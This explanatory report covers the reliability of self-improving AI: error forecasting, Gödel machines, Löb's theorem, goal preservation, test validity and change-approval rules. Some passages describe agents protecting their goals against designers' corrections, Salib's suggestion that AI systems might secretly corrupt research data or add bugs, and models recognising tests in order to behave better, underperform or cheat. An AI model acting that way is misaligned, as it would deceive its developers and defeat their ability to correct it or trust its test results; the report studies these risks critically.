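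In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, the models' knowledge of what to aim for improved faster than their ability to follow a steady path towards it.

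A model can become less erratic even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. If a larger model reduces squared bias from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 3, total error falls from 10 to 4, but the share from variance rises from 40 to 75 per cent. In the Qwen3 experiment, larger models were more accurate at every level of difficulty, and the errors that remained on the hardest questions were less systematic.

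Random errors are hard to forecast but fairly easy to catch, because a second attempt will often give a different answer. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging attempts reduced variance in proportion to their number but left bias unchanged. Repeated attempts are of little use once an agent has sent an email or deleted a file. People can plan around systematic errors once they know about them, but running the task again will only repeat them.

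Hägele's team expects failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This prediction goes some way beyond the evidence, which comes from models released in 2025 and from tasks with clear right answers. The team also warns that bias could dominate if the training objective is badly specified, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong objective more accurately. Self-improvement loops often optimize a faulty score, so this exception may matter more for them than the main result.

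### From sudden abilities to forecast scores

Researchers had earlier disagreed about whether anyone could predict what the next model would be able to do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which appeared in larger models but not smaller ones and could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps in ability came from the way researchers scored the answers.

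Adding large numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p^10. As *p* rises from 80 to 90 to 98 per cent, the share of correct answers rises from 11 to 35 to 82 per cent. Steady progress in per-digit accuracy looks like a leap if the test accepts only complete answers. The leap is still real for someone who needs the whole sum. A forecaster who tracked per-digit accuracy could have predicted it, but it is hard to know in advance which smooth measure to track.

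Forecasters now mostly track indexes that combine many benchmarks. Naam reports a rule of thumb that a five-point rise on one of these, the Epoch Capabilities Index, corresponds to about one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) used a similar method to predict a 50 per cent horizon of about 16 hours for Mythos Preview before METR published a result. METR's figure of at least 16 hours is consistent with this prediction, but it would be equally consistent with a prediction of 40 hours. The relationship fitted the 14 earlier reasoning models in Donahue's data very closely, but a close fit is partly to be expected because both quantities rise with each generation.

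The indexes can also shift. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, a post on the statistics blog abstatisticalconsulting, notes that Anthropic based its score for Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for previous launches. The scores of earlier models changed slightly as a result, so the relationship between AECI scores and time horizons had to be recalculated before making a forecast.

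An accurate forecast of a benchmark score can still be a poor guide to performance at work. Naam used data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of task that each company's models could complete with 80 per cent success in its own research. His estimates were about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, while forecasts based on the capability index were 41 and 33 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR times testers who are new to each project, and an expert who knows the work can be up to ten times faster. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while researchers give models vaguer requests. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure himself to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but only a very large correction would close the gap.

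METR has since added more open-ended work to its tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, says that models are still improving rapidly on tasks where a program can check the answer but do less well on tasks that need judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, a result that extrapolating from coding scores would not have predicted.

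### Capability gained through self-improvement

More capable systems are not generally less predictable. Newer models fail less often on a given task and estimate their overall success rate better, and their benchmark scores follow trends that can be forecast. But their individual steps may well be harder to foresee, and researchers have made little progress in predicting which tasks they will fail. More of the error is random on long tasks, where people most need warning of a failure.

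None of these studies separates the effect of a system's capability from the effect of how it gained that capability. People directed the development of the models tested. Even at Anthropic, where AI now does much of the work, staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI assistance and not through fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

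A direct test would compare two equally accurate agents, one improved by engineers and the other by a self-improvement loop, using measures like those of Rabanser and colleagues. The result could go either way. The Darwin Gödel Machine learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best, which may reduce random errors much as averaging does. But a loop that rewards only accuracy does nothing to preserve calibration or consistency, just as the coding scores in Shao and colleagues' experiments did nothing to preserve refusals.

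A self-improvement loop could also include consistency in its score, but this would be expensive. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, running each of 60 tasks five times would raise the cost of testing one agent from about $350 to $1,750. Tests with reworded instructions or broken tools would add to that.

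## What can be proved about a system that rewrites itself

Extra tests add to the resources a self-improvement loop needs and still cover only the cases someone runs. A proof can cover every case, including changes the system has not made yet. Researchers have therefore asked whether a system could prove that a rewrite is an improvement before making it.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. (The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces this proof with tests.) The program starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. It then repeats three steps:

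1. The searcher writes a candidate rewrite and tries to build a proof about it. Every line of the proof must be an axiom, a reading of the machine's own memory, or a consequence of earlier lines.
2. A built-in routine checks whether the proof has reached a statement called the target theorem.
3. If it has, the program runs the rewrite, which may replace everything, including the searcher. Otherwise the search continues.

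The target theorem states that

u(rewrite now) > u(keep the present code),

where *u* is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The right-hand side includes whatever the present code might do later, such as finding a better rewrite. Suppose a rewrite would raise expected reward from 100 to 110, but the present code can expect to find one worth 130 tomorrow. Keeping the present code is then worth almost 130, so the target theorem is false and the machine waits.

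By Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem, if a Gödel machine's axioms are consistent, any rewrite it makes is worth more than waiting for its searcher to find an alternative. The rewrite may not be the best one possible, since the theorem compares it only with what that particular searcher could be expected to find.

The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the rewards and costs, the laws of probability, and whatever its designers know about the environment. If they are wrong about the environment, a flawless proof can still lead to a harmful rewrite. The proof concerns expected reward, so it doesn't guarantee any single result. A machine rewarded for the number of invoices it enters might correctly prove that it should stop checking them. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments the machine does best by "becoming dumb", deleting its proof searcher so that it can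 repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible.

### Why nobody has built a practical one

In a simple world the proofs can be short. If pressing a lever always brings a reward, the machine can easily prove that it should end its long preparations and start pressing. It may also be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worthwhile, because the proof only has to show that the faster version is better, not how much either version is worth. But a coding agent's success depends on a trained model and on what its users ask for, and nobody has axioms from which to derive how a new prompt will change the share of bugs that the model fixes.

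The search is also extremely slow. Schmidhuber's searcher tries out small programs that write proofs. If there are *K* possible instructions, it gives a program of *l* instructions a share of about K^(−l) of the time. With 10 possible instructions, a program 20 instructions long gets a share of 10^(−20). If that is the right program and it needs one second to run alone, the searcher could take about three trillion years to finish running it. Schmidhuber proves that this search is optimal, but only in a technical sense that ignores constant factors like this one. The machine could replace its searcher with a faster one, but it would first have to find a proof using the slow one.

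Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic, and that a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine must therefore miss some real improvements, even with unlimited time to search for proofs. This limits its progress but does not make it less reliable, since a machine that never finds a proof keeps running its original code.

### Löb's theorem

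A rewrite that replaces the searcher also affects every later rewrite. According to Schmidhuber, the proof of the first change must therefore take the later ones into account. The natural argument is that the successor will make only changes it has proved useful, so those changes will be useful. This assumes that whatever the successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same axioms, the machine is assuming that its own proofs are trustworthy.

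Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, limits what a proof system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. The system can prove "if this claim is provable in the system, then it is true" only for claims it can already prove.

In symbols, let T be a proof system strong enough to reason about its own proofs. T ⊢ P means that T proves P, and □P is the statement, in T's own language, that T proves P. The theorem is:

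if T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P.

The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself and says, "If T proves S, then P is true."

1. If T proves S, then it also proves that it has proved S. Combining this with what S says, it proves P. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves □S → □P.
2. By assumption, T proves □P → P. It therefore proves □S → P.
3. But that is exactly what S says, so T has proved S.
4. T can confirm that it has proved S, so by step 2 it proves P.

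If P is a false statement such as 0 = 1, then "if this system can prove P, P is true" amounts to "this system cannot prove 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, a system that proved the second statement about itself would also prove 0 = 1, so a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

### Why an agent cannot approve its equal

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied the theorem to agents that build other agents. They call an agent "tiling" if it will approve the construction of a very similar agent, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. The most straightforward design fails, for the following reason:

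1. Agent A takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. A considers building B, which follows the same rule and uses the same T, but searches for proofs faster.
3. A cannot list B's future actions, because of the Vingean uncertainty that any agent has about a more capable one. It has to reason from B's rule instead.
4. The rule tells A that T will have proved the safety of any action *b* that B takes. To conclude that *b* really is safe, A needs □Safe(b) → Safe(b) for every action that B might take.
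5. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this for an action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. If T proved it for all actions, it would prove that every action is safe, including the harmful ones.
6. So A cannot approve B by this argument, even though B is as careful as A.

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls A's inability to trust B the Löbian obstacle. Someone with good reason to believe that T proves only true statements can see that B's actions will be safe, so the obstacle does not show that B is dangerous, but A cannot reach that conclusion within T.

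### Ways round the obstacle

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Adding the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true gives a stronger system, T₁, and repeating the step gives T₂, T₃ and so on. An agent that uses T₅₀ can approve a successor that uses T₄₉, which can approve one that uses T₄₈. After 50 rewrites the chain reaches T₀ and has to stop. Each version can also prove less than the one before, even though the rewrites are meant to improve the system.

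The agent could instead check only the form of the successor's rule. A can prove that B acts only on proofs in T, because this is a fact about B's code and requires no trust in T. People who trust T can then conclude that the whole chain is safe, but A still cannot. Requiring every successor to use T also prevents later versions from adopting a better proof system. If the proof checker is outside the code that the system can rewrite, no version has to trust the next, but the checker also never improves, and every action has to wait for a proof.

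Another approach is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, since Löb's theorem is about proof and not about high confidence. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve similar successors. Demski and colleagues sketch results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan that looked best before it received its evidence.

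Even if an agent is nearly certain that each rewrite is safe, the chance that all of them are safe can fall as they accumulate. If the agent is 99 per cent sure of each change, and the risks are independent, the chance that 50 changes are all safe is 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. A probabilistic agent can therefore avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem and still have good reason to limit the number of changes.

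Ordinary probability theory also has trouble with mathematical claims, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, which no real program does. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with a criterion called logical induction. It treats each mathematical statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's price for a share is the probability it assigns to the statement.

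Suppose a reasoner sets prices for shares that pay $1 if a statement is true. For the statement that the trillionth decimal digit of pi is 7, a reasoner that has not calculated the digit might set a price of 10 cents. If it set a price of 20 cents for many statements of this kind, a trader could profit by selling it shares, because only about one in ten would pay out. Roughly speaking, a reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that uses a reasonably fast program and risks a limited sum can make unlimited profits from it.

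Garrabrant and colleagues show that a reasoner that meets the logical induction criterion often assigns sensible probabilities to statements well before it can prove them, and that it comes to place strong trust in its own reasoning. Löb's theorem rules out this kind of trust for a system that relies on proof alone. However, *Logical Induction* (2016) presents the criterion as a first step, and compares it with an uncomputable ideal of prediction, not with efficient methods. The theory covers what to believe, but an agent that rewrites itself also has to decide what to do, and the long-run guarantees do not establish how soon its probabilities will be good enough for that.

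### What Rice's theorem rules out

People could avoid the problem of self-trust by using a separate program to check each new version. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral thesis that no such checker can be perfect for all programs. His theorem concerns partial computable functions, which are functions that some program computes, possibly without giving an output for every input. It states:

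*Let C be a set of partial computable functions that is neither empty nor the set of all of them. Then no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the function that the program computes belongs to C.*

C can be any property of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. For example, C might be the property of never outputting a command to delete a database. Suppose someone had a checker that could always tell whether a program has this property. They could take any program M and any input *x*, and write a new program that runs M on *x*, hides its output, and then outputs the delete command. The new program would output the command if and only if M stops on *x*, so the checker's answer would reveal whether M stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program and input,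 so the checker cannot exist.

The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. Suppose only one line of a payment program can send money, and it runs only when the amount is below £1,000. A programmer can prove in a few steps that the program never sends a payment of £1,000 or more. The proof holds no matter what AI model suggests the payments, so it would still hold if a self-improvement loop replaced the model every night. The proof fails if the loop can edit the line that enforces the limit. It also does not show that a payment of £900 is correct.

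A checker can also work for many programs if it is allowed to reject the ones it cannot verify. For example, it might accept only rewrites that come with a proof. It would then reject some safe rewrites but accept no unsafe ones, provided that the proof covers the right property and the checker has no bugs.

Schmidhuber argues that Rice's theorem hardly matters for a machine with a limited lifetime, because the theorem depends on infinitely many possible inputs. It also hardly matters for a language model with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its prompts and answers. A computer could in principle test such a model on every prompt, but a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10^470 prompts of 100 fragments each. Testing for a property such as "misleading" would also require a formal definition of it. These problems hinder proofs about present AI systems more than Rice's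 theorem does.

### When an agent keeps its goals

Even a system that cannot prove much about its successors may have a reason to protect its goals. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would do so, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system also pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that whether an agent protects its goals depends on how it evaluates the future.

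Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its utility function gives it a score between 0 and 1 at each step, depending on how well it plays. A bug in the interface lets it replace this function with one that always returns 1. Three kinds of agent treat the opportunity differently:

| Agent | Which utility function it uses to judge the future | Whose behaviour it predicts | What it does |
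|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Its present or its changed self | Replaces its utility function |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | Its present self, as if nothing would change | Is indifferent, and may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Its changed self | Rejects changes that its present utility function rates as worse |

Suppose a reward one step later counts for 0.9 of a reward now. An agent that scores *r* at every step expects a total of r/(1 − 0.9), or 10*r*. If good play earns 0.6 per step, keeping the present utility function is worth 6. After the change, the agent would no longer try to play chess well and would earn only 0.1 per step by the old function. The hedonistic agent counts the new function's score of 1 per step and values the change at 10, so it changes its function. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing well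 either way, so it values both options at 6. The realistic agent sees that the change is worth only 1 and keeps its present function.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal plan, every version it turns into will also act optimally by the original utility function. The agent can still make harmless changes to itself, such as speeding up its calculations. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the effects of its changes and judges them by its current utility function.

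This strong result rests on two demanding assumptions, that the agent optimises perfectly and that it knows what each modification will do. The theorem covers only changes to the agent itself, so it does not rule out the chess player hacking the board to make it report a win.

Stable goals also have a drawback. If the designers want to correct a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist. An agent meant to learn its goals gradually may modify itself so that it stops learning. It would behave more predictably than the hedonistic agent, but people would have less control over it.

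### Agents that make small mistakes

The guarantee does not survive imperfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents whose choices can fall short of the best option by up to a small amount ε. They found that after *t* steps of possible self-modification, the greatest loss of future value is, up to a constant factor,

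min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)),

where γ is the discount factor, the 0.9 in the chess example. The second term is the most value that the agent could possibly lose. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives:

| Step | Greatest loss, out of a possible 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 |

The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. A loss of 10 at step 67 counts for 10 × 0.9^66 today, slightly less than 0.01. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may therefore accept a change that will eventually destroy everything it values. This can happen sooner if the agent discounts the future more heavily.

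Other imperfections are less harmful in this model. If the agent optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong information about its goals or its environment, the possible loss does not grow with time. For example, the formula gives a loss of 0.2 at every step for an error of 0.01 in the utility function. The agent's information is wrong from the start, but the agent has no reason to make changes that it judges to be bad.

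Tětek and colleagues describe the worst case and do not claim that every imperfect agent will decline this fast. They also assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that no person corrects it. Restricting the changes or correcting the agent might prevent the decline, but the guarantee would then come from those controls and not from the agent's rationality. The theory fits present language models even less well, since nobody has shown that they maximise a fixed utility function.

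### Whether an AI would want a successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the difficulty of preserving goals. He argues that a more capable AI threatens the AI that builds it for the same reasons that it threatens people, so an AI that cannot be sure its successor will share its goals has reason not to build one. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as metaphors for how a goal-seeking system would act.

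Copying its goal into a successor may not help an AI. Suppose an AI gets credit for each paper clip it makes and gives its successor the same rule. The successor gets credit only for its own paper clips, so the two compete for metal. The AI could link both systems to one shared score, but training does not reliably produce a system that cares about the score. An AI that earned its rewards by bending wire might come to value bending for its own sake. A successor that finds casting faster and comes to value casting will make more paper clips but still fail by the first AI's standard.

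Salib expects an AI to acquire three abilities in order of difficulty: seeing the danger of a misaligned successor, building a better AI, and aligning it. Most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. If the abilities arrive in that order, an AI that could improve itself would already know the risk and would wait until it could align the result. Salib predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if AI systems can influence it, which would give people time to solve alignment first. If alignment is easier than he thinks, AI systems might not wait, but people would probably solve it soon as well.

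### Replies to Salib

An AI may still have reason to build a risky successor. Suppose it values its present situation at 50, an aligned successor at 100 and a misaligned one at 0. If *p* is the chance that the successor is aligned, building it has an expected value of 100*p*, so the AI should build it when *p* is above 50 per cent. If its developers are about to replace it anyway, its present situation might be worth only 10, and a chance of just over 10 per cent would be enough. Salib recognises that people tend to stop running obsolete models, but treats this as a reason for AI systems to obstruct human research. It could equally be a reason for them to risk building successors of their own.

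Many improvements also carry less risk than training a new model. A change to the scaffold leaves the weights alone, and any goals the model has are stored mostly in the weights. Salib considers two other low-risk options, exact copies and faster hardware, but argues that copies with self-centred goals would compete with each other and that running much faster might itself change an AI's priorities. These doubts are reasonable but weaker than his case against training a successor, and they hardly apply to scaffold changes such as a better file editor.

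The most serious objection is that the AI may not be what decides whether it improves itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and SEAL, a human-written rule keeps the changes that score well, whatever the model would prefer. Developers have commercial reasons to run such loops, and OpenAI has said that one of its models helped train another. Salib accepts that people could push AI beyond human ability themselves, and he considers it a serious danger that they might do so with AI tools that are unaware of their own goals. He does not count this as self-improvement, because he is arguing against the claim that a rational AI would choose to improve itself. Even if he is right about that choice, his conclusion may give little reason to expect fewer self-improvement loops.

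Salib suggests that AI systems could resist by corrupting researchers' data, adding bugs to their code or producing false results that lead to dead ends. He presents this as a way AI might save people from building something worse. But if a developer's models secretly spoiled its research, the developer could no longer rely on the models' work or on the tests they helped run.

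## How long a test result stays valid

Nobody can prove much about how a trained model will behave, so the evidence that a system is reliable comes mostly from tests. A test result describes the version tested, and every change the system then makes to itself puts that result further out of date.

### What a clean test run supports

Suppose a system fails a share *p* of its tasks. The chance that it gets through *n* independent tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives

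p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

If a system completes n test tasks without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of a clean run. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, a tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. One failure in those 3,000 tasks would raise the bound to about 0.16 per cent.

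If a loop produces 20 versions and the tester divides the same 3,000 tasks equally among them, each version gets 150. Passing all 150 tasks then supports only the claim that a version's failure rate is below 2 per cent.

The bound is also misleading if the loop uses test runs to choose its versions. Suppose all 20 versions fail 2 per cent of tasks. Each has about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 150 tasks, but the chance that at least one of them does is 63 per cent. A loop that keeps rewriting itself until a version passes will eventually produce one that passes by luck.

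The trials also have to be independent. If the 3,000 trials are 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, and the system always gets the same result on the same task, the tester has only 30 results and can claim only that the rate is below about 10 per cent.

Tests also have to resemble the system's real work. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that people should assess reliability for particular users and conditions. For example, GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one reading test and 55.2 per cent on another. If nine-tenths of a user's work resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, the model would answer correctly about 87 per cent of the time. With the opposite mix, it would do so about 59 per cent of the time. Zhao also cites an experiment in which changing the format of questions but not their meaning moved one model's accuracy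 by up to 76 percentage points.

Tests designed to find faults usually use hard or suspicious cases, so they don't measure how often a system fails in ordinary use. Zhao illustrates the difference with a classic study of nine IBM software products. About a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Repairing 100 of these would prevent one failure in 50 years, while repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten. A self-improving system could therefore repair hundreds of its own bugs and hardly become more reliable.

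### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

If all 20 versions pass their 150 tasks, the tester can pool the results, but the bound of 0.1 per cent then applies to the versions' average failure rate. That average would still be 0.1 per cent if 19 versions never failed and the latest failed 2 per cent of the time.

To use the old results for the latest version, the tester has to assume a limit on how much worse one change can make the system. If no change adds more than δ to the failure rate, and the tester pools the *k* most recent versions, the bound for the latest one is

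3/(150k) + δ(k − 1)/2.

The first term shrinks as the tester includes more versions. The second grows, because older versions may differ more from the latest.

| Most that one change can add to the failure rate | Versions worth pooling | Upper bound for the latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 percentage points | 20 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 percentage points | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 percentage points | 3 | 1.2% |
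| No known limit | 1 | 2% |

Tests can't establish a limit as small as 0.01 points, since detecting that difference would take far more than 150 tasks. The limit has to come from knowledge of what the change can affect. *Addressing Components' Evolvement and Execution Behavior to Measure Component-Based Software Reliability* shows how this works in ordinary software. A program can take many paths through its components, and replacing one component affects only the paths that use it. Engineers can recalculate their estimates for those paths and keep the others.

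The same reasoning applies to some changes to a scaffold. If a system rewrites its tool for reading spreadsheets, old results on tasks that never call the tool should still hold. But if the change also alters the tool's description in the model's prompt, it may affect every task. After an update to the weights, the assumption that some old results still hold is hard to defend, because every answer uses the same weights, and training on harmless coding tasks has been enough to make a model less safe.

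When nobody can trace the effects of a change, engineers have to estimate them. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that old data is often a poor guide to a changed system. It recommends estimating how much the change will alter reliability, which requires expert judgement. This is reasonable for a new pump that resembles ten earlier ones, but an engineer judging a change that an AI system devised may have no comparable cases.

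Better records would at least show which results need replacing. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Bate, 2014) proposes attaching a version number and a list of inputs to each piece of evidence, so that a program can search for results that depend on something out of date. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy et al., 2025) distinguishes evidence that engineers can show by analysis is still valid from evidence they must produce again, which may take little effort or may require a physical test. For a self-improving system, such records would have to cover every component it can edit, including its memory.

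### Regression tests, staged release and rollback

Software engineers routinely rerun tests that earlier versions passed, a practice called regression testing. This catches a repair that breaks something else, if a test covers what broke. It misses new kinds of failure, and it becomes useless if the system has trained on the answers. It can also miss a slow decline. If each version may score up to half a percentage point below the one before, 20 accepted changes can lower the score by 10 points without a single failed comparison. Comparing every version with the original as well would reveal the decline.

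In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a small share of users first and extends it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. This catches problems that the test designers did not imagine, because the tasks are real. It tends to miss rare faults. If the first stage covers 1,000 tasks, a fault that affects one task in 10,000 has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing. It also misses faults that take time to develop, as when the customer service agent behaved well for 60 rounds before it began granting unreasonable refunds. It can miss plausible wrong answers too, because users may not report them.

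Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, limits the damage from a fault, but only once someone has noticed the fault. It doesn't recall an email the system has already sent or correct the books of a customer who relied on a wrong figure. If the faulty version has already written training data for a successor, the developer also has to find and remove that data.

### When a model recognises a test

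The validity of any test result depends on the system behaving in tests as it does in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from use, puts this in doubt. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, underperform on purpose, or cheat.

Suppose a model fails 2 per cent of the tasks it classifies as real and none of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of test tasks and never mistakes real work for a test, it fails 2 per cent of real tasks but only 0.4 per cent of test tasks. A larger test of the same kind would measure the 0.4 per cent rate more precisely, but would still understate the failure rate in use.

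In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that a model had become more likely to mention in its written reasoning that it was being tested. The rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run. Anthropic reported a rise in test awareness from 20 to 80 per cent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the same month. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced such awareness in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to tell whether awareness is rising or falling between models. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it.

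*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use. The researchers showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether it seemed to come from a test. A transcript's score was the share of answers that classified it as an evaluation. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen evaluation scored higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use, with ties counting half. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The models ranged from 76 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

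Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming it answers honestly. All the models tended to classify conversations written by Claude models as real, whoever the user was, and which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores.

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of whether 25 models complied with requests more or less often when they inferred that their outputs were under observation. The difference exceeded 1 per cent in only five models. The paper also cites a study in which the awareness that models voiced had limited effect on their behaviour. However, Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals linked to awareness and the models' safety-related behaviour changed.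 Awareness can therefore affect test results, but the effect seems small or absent in many models.

A self-improvement loop's own training may change how much awareness of being tested affects the results. If recognising a test helps a version score higher, the loop will tend to keep versions that recognise tests. Training against misbehaviour can have a similar effect. *The Evaluation Differential* discusses work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming, or covertly pursuing other aims, reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Part of the reduction may therefore have come from that awareness. A developer could check by comparing test results with behaviour in ordinary use, though rare and serious failures would provide few cases to compare.

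### Approving changes in advance

Regulators of medical software have dealt for years with products that change after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its application to sell a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out three parts:

- a description of the planned modifications;
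- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts a manufacturer's plan for future changes, the manufacturer can make them without a new application for each one. A company selling tumour-detection software might plan to retrain it every year on scans from new machines, and release the new version only if it finds at least as many tumours as the current version on a separate set of scans. Adding the ability to recommend treatment would fall outside that plan. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the FDA's guidance also covers labelling and explains when a modification still requires a new submission.

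The European Union's AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of regulated products. Before sale, such a system must go through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, explains when later changes require a new assessment. Article 43(4) requires one after a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the initial assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example of what may affect compliance.

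Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. Article 15(4), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, adds a duty to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. A hiring system that learned from its own past rankings could create such a loop.

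Companies do not yet have to meet these requirements. The definition in Article 3(23) has applied since February 2025, but the rules for high-risk systems that give it effect start later. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley reports. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it postponed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment and education, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the amending law, attributes the compliance burden that led to the delay partly to late technical standards.

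Approving changes in advance works best when no other system depends on the one being changed. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery, and two others use that estimate to advise on anaesthetics and to set alarms on the ward. The provider of the risk system recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the ward's alarms were validated with the old risk scores, so they may now work worse, even though nobody changed them.

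The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models use computing power to decide when someone else's modification creates a new model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) puts the threshold at a third of the original model's compute, and adds that the guidelines leave unclear who is responsible for smaller changes. Compute is a poor measure of how a change affects reliability, because fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can weaken a model's safety or pass on a hidden trait while using a tiny fraction of the original training compute.

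### Changes nobody can list in advance

A self-improving system may make changes that its developers have not thought of and so can't describe in a plan. A plan could allow any change that passes the tests, but it would hardly give the description of modifications that the FDA asks for. It would also be only as good as the evaluator, whose errors a self-improvement loop can exploit.

A more promising plan would list limits. For a system that enters invoices, it might allow changes to prompts and tools but not to the weights or the payment software. Each new version would have to complete 3,000 fresh tasks without a serious error, and the firm would return to the last approved version if errors in use rose above a stated rate. Such a plan could limit what a bad prompt could do without specifying the wording of the next prompt.

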